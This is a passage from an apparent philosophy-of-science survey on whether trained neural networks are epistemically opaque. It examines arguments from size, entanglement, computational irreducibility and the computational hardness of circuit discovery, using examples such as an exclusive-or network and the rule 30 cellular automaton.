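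Chang and colleagues applied this to two versions of a hypothetical new particle and found out what the network was using without examining its weights. In one version, the new particle interacted equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, and removing the mass information left the network unable to tell signal from background. In the other, it interacted only with left-handed particles, and the network still did somewhat better than chance without the mass. Its performance fell to chance only when they also removed the rapidity difference, which reflects the angles at which particles fly apart.

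These studies meet the criterion, but it is easy to meet. Meeting it shows only that people can investigate the two kinds of opacity separately. A discovery about one kind could still be the best way to reduce the other. Boge accepts that many methods reduce both at once, and that it sometimes helps to study how the network works before asking what it has learned. Forcing h2 to zero in the exclusive-or network reduced both kinds of opacity.

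Boge's more important point is that the researchers succeeded because they already knew which quantities to test for. Baldi, Chang and their colleagues used simulated data whose physics they understood, and Senior and colleagues worked on proteins whose structures experimenters had already determined. Somebody who uses a network to discover something new doesn't know what to test for. The problem is worst with unsupervised learning, in which the network groups data without labels, because people who choose labels have at least some theory of what the groups are.

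Particle physics could face this situation. Its Standard Model leaves out gravity and dark matter, and theorists do not agree on what should replace it. An unsupervised network might flag a group of collisions that fit no existing theory. Physicists would then have to work out which features set those collisions apart, and they might not yet have the concept they need. Michael Faraday took about two decades to fully develop his concept of magnetic lines of force.

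Boge concludes that discovery may far outpace explanation when scientists are exploring without much theory, an unsupervised network predicts something unexpected, and understanding it would take a radically new concept. He does not say that this must happen, since the right people with the right exotic ideas might turn up, as they did for quantum physics. He also does not say that the features are beyond human comprehension, and quantum mechanics and Faraday's lines suggest the opposite, since people eventually acquired those concepts. Part of his case depends on the technology of 2021, such as his remark that the networks of the time could not describe in words the features they had discovered.

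Boge uses a small exclusive-or network as an example. He observes that the label "exclusive or" already assumes that the 0s and 1s are truth values, when they might equally represent currents in a circuit or whether each of two events occurred. Someone given only the numbers could quickly work out the function but would not know what it represented. That information comes from whoever prepared the data. This is part of what Boge means when he calls deep learning models instrumental. People interpret the inputs and outputs, but the weights in between are only quantities for the training program to adjust and have no particular meaning.

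A referee objected that units in image classifiers do respond to identifiable things such as edges, and that a trained network might contain its own model of the patterns in its data. Boge replied that a model is a tool that a conscious agent uses, so the network has no internal model until a scientist constructs one by interpreting it. This may be right about the word "model", but it does little to support pessimism. If researchers can construct an accurate account of what h2 responds to, it matters little to them whether the network in some sense already contained that account.

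### Representations that people cannot interpret

Humphreys himself came to attribute the opacity of networks to how they represent information. In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017), Alvarado and Humphreys asked whether some representations that computers construct are "permanently unknowable", since their features do not correspond to familiar concepts. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, traces how Humphreys developed this idea in his last papers on the subject. A network's representations are implicit, so people must perform some inference or transformation to find out what they refer to, and the methods for doing so are often unknown. The representations are also distributed, meaning that many units together represent a feature and each unit helps to represent many features, whereas in an ordinary scientific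 model one variable usually stands for one thing.

A network with two units can illustrate this. Suppose it tracks two quantities, f and g, but one unit's activation is f + g and the other's is f − g, so neither unit represents f or g alone. If the activations are 4 and 2, an observer who examines the units one at a time will not find the encoded values, 3 and 1. But half the sum of the activations is f, and half their difference is g. The representation is implicit and distributed, yet easy to interpret for someone who knows the right transformation. The exclusive-or network doesn't even require a transformation, because h1 is the number of inputs equal to one and h2 indicates whether both are.

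A distributed representation is therefore not necessarily unknowable. That depends on whether people can find a way to transform it and can understand the result. When Humphreys says that the methods are unknown, he is describing the state of research. He goes further when he suggests that networks may represent aspects of reality that humans are "perhaps not even able to interpret". That would be a different kind of obstacle, but he raises it only as a possibility. Neither he nor Alvarado gives an example of a feature that people have been shown to be unable to grasp, at least in the passages that Ratti discusses.

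There is also some doubt about the word "representation". In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) points out that AI researchers use it for an observed pattern of activations, and that what makes sense in one field may be incoherent in another. Such a pattern need not stand for anything, and if it doesn't, a person who cannot say what it stands for is not missing any knowledge.

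Ratti describes more concretely what people lose when networks construct their own features. In psychiatry, experts used to help choose the variables that a program would extract from a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex. A convolutional network instead passes filters over the image and learns which filters to use. The resulting numbers may predict a diagnosis well but measure something that means nothing to a psychiatrist. Ratti calls this a loss of "epistemic control", by which he means that scientists can no longer fully establish whether a system meets the standards of their field, or trace how it arrived at its output.

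Ratti nevertheless thinks that Humphreys was too pessimistic about machines pushing people out of the centre of science. One reason is that the loss depends on the researcher's goal. In cancer genomics, a biologist who wants to explain a tumour has to identify the molecules involved and how they form a mechanism. Larger models tend to predict better, but their parts are harder to match to the parts of a mechanism, and Ratti calls this "an impossible task" for the best models. A biologist who only wants to sort tumours into types does not need the mechanism and can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti's other reason is that people still make most of the decisions that shape a machine learning system. They decide, for example, what counts as a representative dataset and whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm.

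Neither reason makes the representations any easier to interpret. They limit the damage, and Ratti admits that there is some, because scientists who adopt these tools may drift towards prediction and away from the explanations they originally wanted. Although Ratti criticises pessimism, Ratti also uses the strongest word in this discussion, "impossible", arguing that people cannot grasp a mechanism with very many parts. This argument depends on the number of parts and does not require any feature to be alien to human thought.

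### Which properties of a network make it opaque

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist and philosopher, addressed the question of size in 2024. Others had attributed the opacity of deep networks to various properties, usually without checking whether the property was enough to cause opacity. Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot, upon inspection, say why in general it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot, upon inspection, say how its parameters resulted from the training data.

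To test each property, he adds it to a model that everyone considers transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He uses decision trees, which are sets of nested if-then questions, and Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separate probabilities for each piece of evidence, such as how often a given word appears in favourable film reviews. The results for five properties follow.

| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | One of Søgaard's reasons |
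|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | the model has very many parameters | yes | no | nobody can keep a million nested questions in mind, but each parameter can still be easy to calculate from the data |
| Continuity | values can vary smoothly | no | no | a small tree that asks about height and age is easy to follow |
| Nonlinearity | outputs are not simple weighted sums | no | no | simple tax systems with thresholds are nonlinear |
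| Instrumentality | parameters have no defined meaning | no | no | scientists often combine variables, as when they multiply volume by density to get mass |
| Incrementality | training uses small batches in a random order | no | yes | the final parameters can depend on an order that nobody recorded |

One of Søgaard's transparent decision trees classifies objects by colour and shape. It outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. If "red" and "box" are each written as 1, this is exclusive or. The exclusive-or network computes the same function with nine parameters, so it is not inference-opaque on his account, even though it is continuous and nonlinear.

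Søgaard says that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if it learned from a random sequence of examples and nobody recorded the order. Suppose a single parameter starts at 0.5, and each example moves it halfway towards a target. One example has the target 0 and the other has the target 1. If the 0 comes first, the parameter goes to 0.25 and then 0.625. If the 1 comes first, it goes to 0.75 and then 0.375. With thousands of examples, nobody could work backwards from the final value to the sequence that produced it. Saving the order and the starting values would remove this kind of opacity, at least for a small network. Søgaard accepts that the information is available when the training history is, although for a large network there would be far too much of it to take in.

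He also sees little problem with access to the workings of a large network. A computer could print out every multiplication, and the only obstacle is that there are too many. He therefore recommends looking for smaller models that summarise the large one. He points out that a very short summary is easy to understand but leaves things out or gets them wrong, while a faithful one may be too long. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that had a million parameters would still have 50,000. So he is calling a large network opaque to experts who inspect it without such summaries. His "cannot" refers to the limits of human memory and attention, and he doesn't suggest that better tools would be useless.

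Søgaard concludes from his results that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them, contrary to Boge's argument. Other learning methods are also large, instrumental and incremental. He considers the objection that the five properties might cause opacity together, even though most of them do not separately. He replies that he has found no inference-opaque small model in the literature. He proposes as a bold hypothesis that none exist, but admits that he has not proved that size is the only cause.

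The hypothesis is plausible, but the test adds each property to a small model, so it might miss a property that causes opacity only in large ones. In a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters, a reader can pick any parameter and say what it means, such as how often "dreadful" occurs in favourable reviews, but a reader who picks one weight from a neural network of the same size usually learns nothing. Both models are inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition, although the classifier is opaque only because it has too many parameters to survey, while people do not know what the network's individual weights contribute. This difference seems to result from instrumentality and size combined.

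### The lack of higher-level descriptions

*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) starts with statements by working scientists and commentators who call machine learning opaque. Beisbart finds that they are complaining about various difficulties, such as trouble predicting accurately what a model will do. He compares these complaints to the symptoms of a disease and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is the correct diagnosis.

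He answers that Humphreys's notion applies to some forms of machine learning and accounts for some of the trouble. Another cause is that researchers "currently lack informative higher-level descriptions" of the models. For the exclusive-or network, the phrase "exclusive or" is such a description. A person who knows it can predict the network's output for any pair of truth values without doing any multiplication. Engineers have no comparable description for predicting what a language model will do with a new question.

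The word "currently" makes this the most modest of the claims about networks, since it implies nothing about what people can know in the future. Given this claim, Beisbart sees two ways to use the term "opacity". It could cover all the difficulties that scientists have with machine learning, or only the specific problem that does most to explain them. The choice affects what would count as progress, because good higher-level descriptions of large networks would make them less opaque in the broad sense, but not if the word meant only the inability to know every step.

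## Four arguments that a computation cannot be known

Beisbart thinks that researchers merely lack higher-level descriptions of large networks at present. If so, they may find them later. Anyone who believes they never will needs a reason that further research could not overturn. The literature contains four main candidates: a computation may have too many steps to follow, its parts may be too entangled to understand separately, there may be no quicker way to find its outcome than to run it, or an adequate explanation may be too hard to find or too long to grasp. Some of these reasons apply only to people working without computers, while others, if they held, would apply to any reasoner.

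### Length

The simplest argument is about the number of steps:

1. To know a computation, a person has to know every step in it.
2. The only way to know every step is to go through them one by one.
3. A large network's computation has more steps than anyone could go through in a lifetime.
4. So nobody can know a large network's computation.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, it uses every weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with a hundred billion weights carries out about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token need fewer. At one operation a second, with no breaks, a person would need about 6,300 years to reproduce the computation for a single token of the hundred-billion-weight model if it uses all its weights.

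A million people who divided the work perfectly would need about 2.3 days. This matters because Humphreys applied his definitions to groups as well as individuals. Together the million people would go through every step, though each person would see only 200,000 steps. But current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a question. The same million people would need about 63 years to work through 10,000 tokens, and many of them would die before the work was finished.

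These figures are for people working at their own pace, so they support Creel's view that the obstacle is size and not speed. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton had called a model "simulatable" if a person could take the inputs and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. Creel objects that a person could follow one run without knowing the system, because one path might be easy to trace, such as when an input immediately produces an error message, while the rest remains obscure. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. No computer could try them all, so the argument from length might seem to rule out such knowledge for any reasoner, not only people.

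It would do so only if a reasoner had to learn about cases one at a time. There are roughly 10²⁰⁰ pairs of hundred-digit numbers, but anyone who can add in columns and carry knows how the method handles all of them. Creel similarly thinks that a whole system becomes transparent to people who know how its parts relate, and that tracing every path is no substitute for that knowledge.

The argument holds only for people without tools. Nobody could check a large model's arithmetic by hand, and no discovery about networks will change that. But a second computer can check the arithmetic behind a token in seconds. Relying on that check may or may not amount to knowing the steps, and Tymoczko and Teller disagreed about essentially this question in the case of the four-colour theorem.

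### Entanglement

A system may have few enough parts to list and still be impossible to analyze, because nobody can tell what each part contributes. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argued that global climate models are like this. The physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out long before that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because any prediction depends on other assumptions too. Lenhard and Winsberg made the stronger claim that when a complex simulation fails to match the data, scientists cannot trace the failure to a particular component, so they can only judge the model as a whole.

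One cause is the kludges Creel describes, which are patches with no theoretical motivation. Another is that the submodels interact continually, so there are no clean boundaries between them ("fuzzy modularity"). Models also inherit features from their predecessors that have become very hard to change ("generative entrenchment").

*Fixing High-ECS Models*, a 2022 conference paper, applies this to some advanced climate models that gave the wrong value for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. A modeller who suspects that the cloud code caused the error cannot confirm it by examining that code alone, because clouds affect temperature, temperature affects sea ice, and sea ice affects clouds.

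The corresponding argument about networks runs as follows:

1. To know how a system works, one has to know what each part contributes to the result.
2. In an entangled system, the effect of each part depends on the others, so nobody can identify its separate contribution.
3. Trained networks are entangled in this way.
4. So nobody can know how a trained network works.

Lenhard and Winsberg were inconsistent about how strong their conclusion was. Creel quotes a passage in which they call the relevant understanding impossible "by any method", which would rule it out even for people with help of any kind. Elsewhere they say that scientists "have been unable, and are likely to continue to be unable" to trace the models' successes and failures to particular assumptions. This is a forecast about scientific practice, which a good new method could prove wrong.

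In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, Newman (2015) blames opacity in general on poor software engineering. Engineers can't check every path through a large program, but they don't need to if its components are well separated, because that structure helps them find and correct faults. Kludges create "technical debt", which means they save time early on but lead to errors and maintenance that outweigh the savings.

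Newman cites a 2011 study in which Li and colleagues examined the fault records of a large commercial program. Faults that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as faults within one component, and were six to eight times as likely to persist from one release to the next. Newman (2015), in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, adds that 80% of these multi-component faults were concentrated in 20% of the components. So entanglement makes faults harder to correct, but engineers can measure it and find where it is worst.

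It is too late to design a good architecture for programs that are already entangled, but it may still be possible to diagnose their errors. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, argues that climate scientists do succeed in diagnosing their models' errors. They may be relying on a working knowledge of how the models behave that they cannot fully put into words. O'Loughlin suggests that they compile a "repertoire" of known errors to help with future diagnoses.

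Newman's remedy cannot be applied to neural networks in its usual form, because engineers do not assign a job to each group of weights and gradient descent does nothing to keep functions separate. By Newman's standards, a trained network is badly designed software. But Newman also holds that bad design makes software opaque, but not essentially opaque. Someone who agrees could hope for training methods that produce separable parts.

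Duede gives a reason to think that entanglement goes deeper in networks than in climate models. In a 2018 study, Jha and colleagues trained a network to predict the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. They reported that the early layers grouped elements by their place in the periodic table and later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed from the start that the layers represent chemical facts.

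Duede then considers the strongest version of the idea that representations are distributed, in which every weight helps to compute every content, so only the entire function can represent anything. Duede compares this to the Fourier transform, which re-expresses a signal as a sum of waves, so that changing the signal at any one moment changes the waves everywhere. Moreover, adding one training example, altering the learning rate or repeating the training would change what the units respond to. Duede sees no reason to expect a unit to have a definite meaning if that meaning would depend on such accidents of training.

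The Fourier comparison can also support a more hopeful view. In the earlier example, two units have activations f + g and f − g, and a simple calculation recovers f and g. Those activations are the Fourier transform of the pair f and g, and engineers routinely recover signals from their Fourier transforms. So spreading information across a whole network does not show that people cannot extract it.

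Duede's conclusion is also more limited than the one in the argument above. Duede claims that scientists have "no good reason to believe" that a network's parts stand for aspects of the world, which is weaker than claiming that the parts do not. The paper accepts that patterns of activation are representations in another sense, because they have identifiable effects on the network's behaviour. Explaining how a network reaches its output requires knowing those effects, whether or not the patterns also correspond to anything in chemistry.

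The weakest premise is that one has to know each part's separate contribution. In the exclusive-or network, changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 if x2 is 1, so there is no answer to how much x1 contributes on its own. But someone who knows that the network computes exclusive-or isn't missing anything, because that description specifies how the output depends on both inputs together.

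If a part of a network makes no separate contribution, no reasoner can know that contribution, but only because it does not exist. Where a separate contribution exists but is hard to find, calling it "impossible" to know means only that finding it is not feasible at present. The interactions among billions of weights might be too complicated for anyone to describe briefly, but the obstacle would then be the length of the description rather than the entanglement itself.

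### Irreducibility

Some processes may have no shortcut like the formula for the cooling coffee. A process is computationally irreducible if no method of finding its outcome is substantially shorter than running it. Stephen Wolfram popularized the idea and illustrated it with cellular automata. The simplest consist of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule for calculating the next row.

In rule 90, a cell's new value is the exclusive or of its two neighbours. In rule 30, it is the exclusive or of the left neighbour and a second value, which is 1 if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, the two rules give these rows, without the outer 0s:

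| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Over two steps, the middle cell enters the calculation twice and cancels out, so the new value is the exclusive or of the cells two places to the left and two to the right. The same reasoning gives the cells four places away after four steps, eight after eight, and so on for every power of two. A person can therefore get from any starting row to row 1,000 in six updates instead of a thousand, by jumping 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 rows. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30, though one may exist.

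Applied to networks, the argument is:

1. If a process is irreducible, there is no substantially shorter way to find its outcome than to run it.
2. To know how a long process works, a person needs something much shorter than the process itself.
3. The computations of large networks are irreducible.
4. So nobody can know how large networks work.

Humphreys connected irreducibility with opacity in his 2004 book, but he did not think irreducibility was enough to make a process opaque, since his remark about making a process transparent by slowing it down was about irreducible processes. The table supports him, since a reader can check its five rows of rule 30 in a few minutes and then know everything that happened in them. Irreducibility makes a computation hard to know only when the computation is also long. The natural reply to the argument from length is that a short formula could replace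 the steps, but an irreducible process has no such formula.

The lack of a formula mainly prevents prediction. People can still explain a cell's value in rule 30 by pointing to the three cells above it, and they can prove things about rows that nobody has computed. For example, every row begins with a 1, because the first new cell on the left is always the exclusive or of 0 and 1. But nobody knows a better way to find out how changing one cell in row 10 would have changed row 1,000 than to run the rule again. Beisbart treats the ability to answer such questions as part of understanding, so on his account irreducibility limits understanding as well as prediction.

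Computational irreducibility may rule out prediction only of fine detail. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found in 2004 that some cellular automata, though not all, become predictable when only an approximate, large-scale description is needed. A physicist who cannot predict the path of a single molecule can still explain why a gas expands when it is heated. Irreducibility does not settle whether a large network allows a similar kind of explanation.

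Nobody has shown that a trained network is irreducible, and a single forward pass (one trip from input to output) is not an obvious candidate. Rule 30 seems hard to predict because every row depends on the row before it, and the number of rows has no limit. A forward pass allows only a short chain of such dependent steps. In a standard language model, every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. In a model with 100 layers, the 2 × 10¹¹ operations fall into a few hundred successive stages, and a computer can do most of the multiplications within each stage at the same time because they do not depend on one another.

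Generated reasoning removes the limit. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a run of 10,000 tokens through 100 layers can form a chain of up to a million layers, each depending on earlier ones. A model could use such a run to write out rule 30 row by row. If rule 30 is irreducible, nobody could find the last row with much less work. But the model would have written down the rows in between, and a reader could check each against the one above it. Long reasoning can therefore be unpredictable and still leave a record that people can follow. The record is less useful if the text leaves out what determined the answer, and each token still comes from a forward pass that the text does not describe.

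Training is also a long chain of steps, since each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. *The Opacity of Descent*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls optimisation a regime of "essential opacity". Researchers can explain why they chose an architecture and a loss function, but according to the paper they cannot foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find. It discusses grokking, among other phenomena, in which a network suddenly begins to handle new examples correctly long after it has memorised its training examples.

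The paper accepts, however, that researchers can understand the features of a solution after training. Its claim is therefore weaker than essential opacity in Humphreys's sense, because people can understand what a process produces even if they couldn't have predicted it. For example, anatomists can explain how an eye works, although no biologist could have predicted its evolution from the first cells.

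A proof that a network's computation was irreducible would apply to every reasoner, however intelligent, because it would be about how much work the computation requires. To that extent, irreducibility supports the strongest reading of "impossible". But the proof would only rule out finding the outcome with less work. A computer could still run the whole computation, and a person could still understand the rule it follows.

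### Hardness and incompressibility

The last argument is about explanations:

1. To know how a network works, a person needs an explanation that is correct and short enough to grasp.
2. For some networks, either no feasible search would find such an explanation or there is none to find.
3. Large trained networks are among them.
4. So nobody can know how a large trained network works.

Computer scientists have proved versions of the second premise, that some networks are like this. It is hard to show that the networks people actually train are among them.

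Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved hardness results for abstract models of biological networks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, later studied the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks like the exclusive-or network. One of their problems is to find, in a given network, a sufficient circuit no larger than a given size. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the network's output without the rest. In the local version of the problem, the circuit must give the network's output for one particular input, and in the global version, for every possible input.

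The exclusive-or network shows the difference between the two versions. The hidden unit h1 alone gives the right output for (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but for (1, 1) it gives 2 instead of 0. Someone who tested only the first three inputs would conclude that h2 does nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think this kind of gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit seems faithful to the network in tests but fails on other inputs.

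A researcher could find the smallest sufficient circuit by trying every set of neurons, but a network with only 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Deleting neurons one at a time is much quicker but can miss the smallest circuit, because neurons interact. For example, when the input to the exclusive-or network is (1, 1), deleting h2 changes the output from 0 to 2, and then deleting h1 changes it back to 0.

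Adolfi and colleagues proved that the local problem is NP-complete. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The global problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Both problems remain hard, in a precise technical sense, even when the network is shallow and the circuit is small. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one does not help, because finding a reliably close approximation is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues obtained similar results for several other tasks, such as finding a small set of neurons whose removal would change the output.

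Some less ambitious tasks are easy, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which gives the right output for a particular input and contains at least one neuron that the researcher knows it cannot do without. Roughly, the researcher can delete neurons until the output changes and then put the last one back. The circuit may still contain many superfluous neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding such circuits. That would also explain why its circuits are often too large or fail on new inputs.

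These are worst-case results. A proof that a problem is NP-hard typically shows how to turn instances of another hard problem into instances of this one. Here that means constructing networks in which finding the circuit amounts to solving a difficult puzzle. The proof shows that no fast method works for all networks, including the constructed ones, but it does not show that a particular network from ordinary training is a difficult case. The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true, yet programs solve many large instances of it that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the local circuit problem into satisfiability and use those programs.

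They accept that trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. This is weak evidence about the networks, since poor methods would produce the same results even if the circuits were easy to find.

A circuit can also be hard to find without being impossible to know. Anyone can check a proposed local circuit by running it once on the relevant input, so a lucky guess or a good theory could provide an explanation that no systematic search would have found. A global circuit is harder to check because it has to be right for every input.

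If large trained networks turned out to be hard cases, computers would not remove the obstacle, because they face the same limits as people. The argument would then come close to supporting the reading that humans cannot know the computation, whatever help they have. But the theorems concern how much computation a search requires, and do not show that no one could understand the explanation it would find.

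Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies whether a short explanation exists. The paper treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates it. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao's "complexity gap theorem" is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If an explanation matched the model on every input, the two would be the same function and so have the same Kolmogorov complexity.

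The theorem is correct, but an explanation that was wrong about a single prompt out of 10⁴⁷⁰ would satisfy it. The theorem also does not show that any particular model is complex. Consider a function that takes 20 zeros and ones and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd. A table of its outputs has more than a million rows, but one sentence describes it completely. A network that computed it might have thousands of weights. The weights set an upper limit on the complexity of a network's function, because a program could list them, but the shortest program may be far shorter. No general method calculates Kolmogorov complexity, so it is hard to show that a large network has no short description.

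Rao also proves that most functions are not like this. If someone fills in the million rows of the table by tossing a coin, then with very high probability any explanation below a certain length will be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for explanations almost as long as the table, but the proof only works up to about 18% of that length. The stronger claim is false, since standard results on data compression imply that a description about 19% as long as the table can be right for three quarters of the rows. A network that gives good answers to new questions has also found some regularity, which a coin-tossed table lacks, so its function is not random in this way.

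Another of Rao's results concerns functions whose outputs change only gradually as the inputs change. Such a function can be described by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and recording one value for each. With ten divisions per input, two inputs give 100 cells and a hundred inputs give 10¹⁰⁰. Rao takes this growth as part of the reason models with many inputs are so hard to explain, but it shows only that this method of description becomes very long. Rao also states a matching lower limit on description length for all gradually changing functions. A function that always outputs 7 is a counterexample, since a few words describe it exactly however many inputs it has.

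Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the model's environment is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful to the model, and people can interpret the explanation. They call an explanation completely faithful if someone could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as they liked. They rely on the fact that an explanation has to be reasonably short for a person to read and remember it, and do not define interpretability itself.

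Their proof rests on an inequality, which leaves out some smaller terms:

length of the explanation + average surprise ≥ average complexity of the right answer, given the question

Surprise measures, in bits, how low a probability the model gave the right answer, so a good model has a low average surprise. The complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. If complexity averages 1,000 bits and the model's surprise averages 100 bits, a completely faithful explanation must be at least about 900 bits long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given application.

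That may be good advice, but the inequality supports it less than they suggest. A program can always produce an answer by containing it word for word, so the complexity of an answer is never much greater than its length. The inequality therefore cannot show that an explanation must be much longer than a typical answer. For a chatbot whose answers fill a page, the minimum length it sets for an explanation is at most about a page, which anyone can read. The shortest faithful explanation of a chatbot is probably far longer, but showing that would take a different argument.

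One argument starts from how much a model memorises. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025, by training models on random strings, that a language model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 10¹¹ weights could therefore store 45 gigabytes. As ordinary text, this would fill about 50,000 books of 300 pages, and a person who read one a day would need about 137 years to finish them. This is an estimate of capacity, so a particular model may have memorised less. Still, a complete description of the model would have to include every birthday, chemical formula and line of verse it can reproduce, because leaving one out would make the description wrong for some prompt.

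Most of that length might have little to do with how the model works. Nobody could memorise the million entries in a large city's telephone directory, but one sentence explains how to find a number in it. Similarly, a model could use the same mechanism to retrieve thousands of people's birthdays, and an account of that mechanism could be short even if the list of birthdays was very long. Kolmogorov complexity does not separate the mechanism from the stored data, because it measures the length of the whole program, which includes both.

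The comparison with a directory could fail, because a network may use the same weights to store facts and to retrieve them, which would make the retrieval mechanism hard to describe separately from the facts. But the quantity of stored facts is an obstacle only for people without tools. A person with a computer can look up any page in a collection of 50,000 books, even though nobody could remember them all.

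## Which elements of a network have to be known

In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce so much data that nobody could recognise the turbulence or the temperature in it. Humphreys quotes the passage in his 2009 paper, although it causes trouble for a simple reading of his own definition of opacity. Someone who read the whole record would know every step and still not know what a physicist wants to know about water. Knowing every step may not be necessary either, since people measured and explained the temperature of water long before anyone could follow a molecule.

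Humphreys's definition covers only the epistemically relevant elements, and it does not specify what they must be relevant to. Which elements of a network someone has to know therefore depends on their aim, and a part that is important for one aim can be irrelevant to another. A user may want to trust a result, a scientist to explain something in the world, an applicant to know why a bank refused a loan, and a safety engineer to be assured that a system will never do something harmful.

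### Trusting a result

Durán and Formanek hold that the relevant elements are the steps of a justification. If nobody can check these steps, it seems that nobody has good grounds for believing the result. Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that the grounds can lie outside the computation. A belief in a simulation's result is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapted this view from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine makes it likely that the next one will be good too, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

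Durán and Formanek require someone to show that the process is reliable, which Goldman did not. They list four sources of evidence for the reliability of simulations, the first of which has two parts. The last column of the table gives the main difficulty in using each source for a trained network.

| Source | What it offers for a simulation | Difficulty with a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | shows that the program solves the model's equations correctly | engineers can check the training code, but have no intended algorithm to compare with the learned weights |
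| Validation | compares results with measurements | the comparison supports only results for similar inputs |
| Robustness analysis | shows that differently built models agree | networks trained on the same data may share a mistake |
| History of success and failure | gives credit to techniques that have worked before | the credit goes to the training method, not to what this network learned |
| Expert knowledge | experts judge the assumptions and the plausibility of the results | nobody wrote assumptions about the target into the weights |

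As one example of robustness, Durán and Formanek compare two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other whole populations linked by travel. Both gave nearly the same time for the epidemic's peak, although the second predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would fall ill. Since the two rested on quite different assumptions, their agreement is a reason to believe the timing. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source on its own, and verification and validation stronger because of the mathematics behind them. Of these sources, verification transfers least well to networks. Each source also needs evidence of its own reliability, and they admit they cannot specify where that chain of evidence ends.

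In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types: the technical performance of the algorithm, its connection to established science, and the debate through which a research community accepts or rejects it. The chapter's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that its verdicts are still unjustified, because criminality is a social category and the network has no connection to any accepted theory of crime.

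The example shows that accuracy is not enough. Durán also uses it to argue against transparency, but less convincingly. Durán is right that listing the facial features behind a verdict could not justify it, but such a list could give a critic an excellent reason to reject the verdict. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of transparency might say something similar.

Reliability also holds only over some range of cases, and *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* points out that the theory gives no way to find that range. One network that replaced part of a climate model was accurate in tests, but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes this to the network's failure to represent the physical processes. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, avoids the problem for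 most single proteins because the library of known structures it learned from is nearly complete. Users may not need to know what a network represents if they stay within the tested range, but they probably do if they go beyond it.

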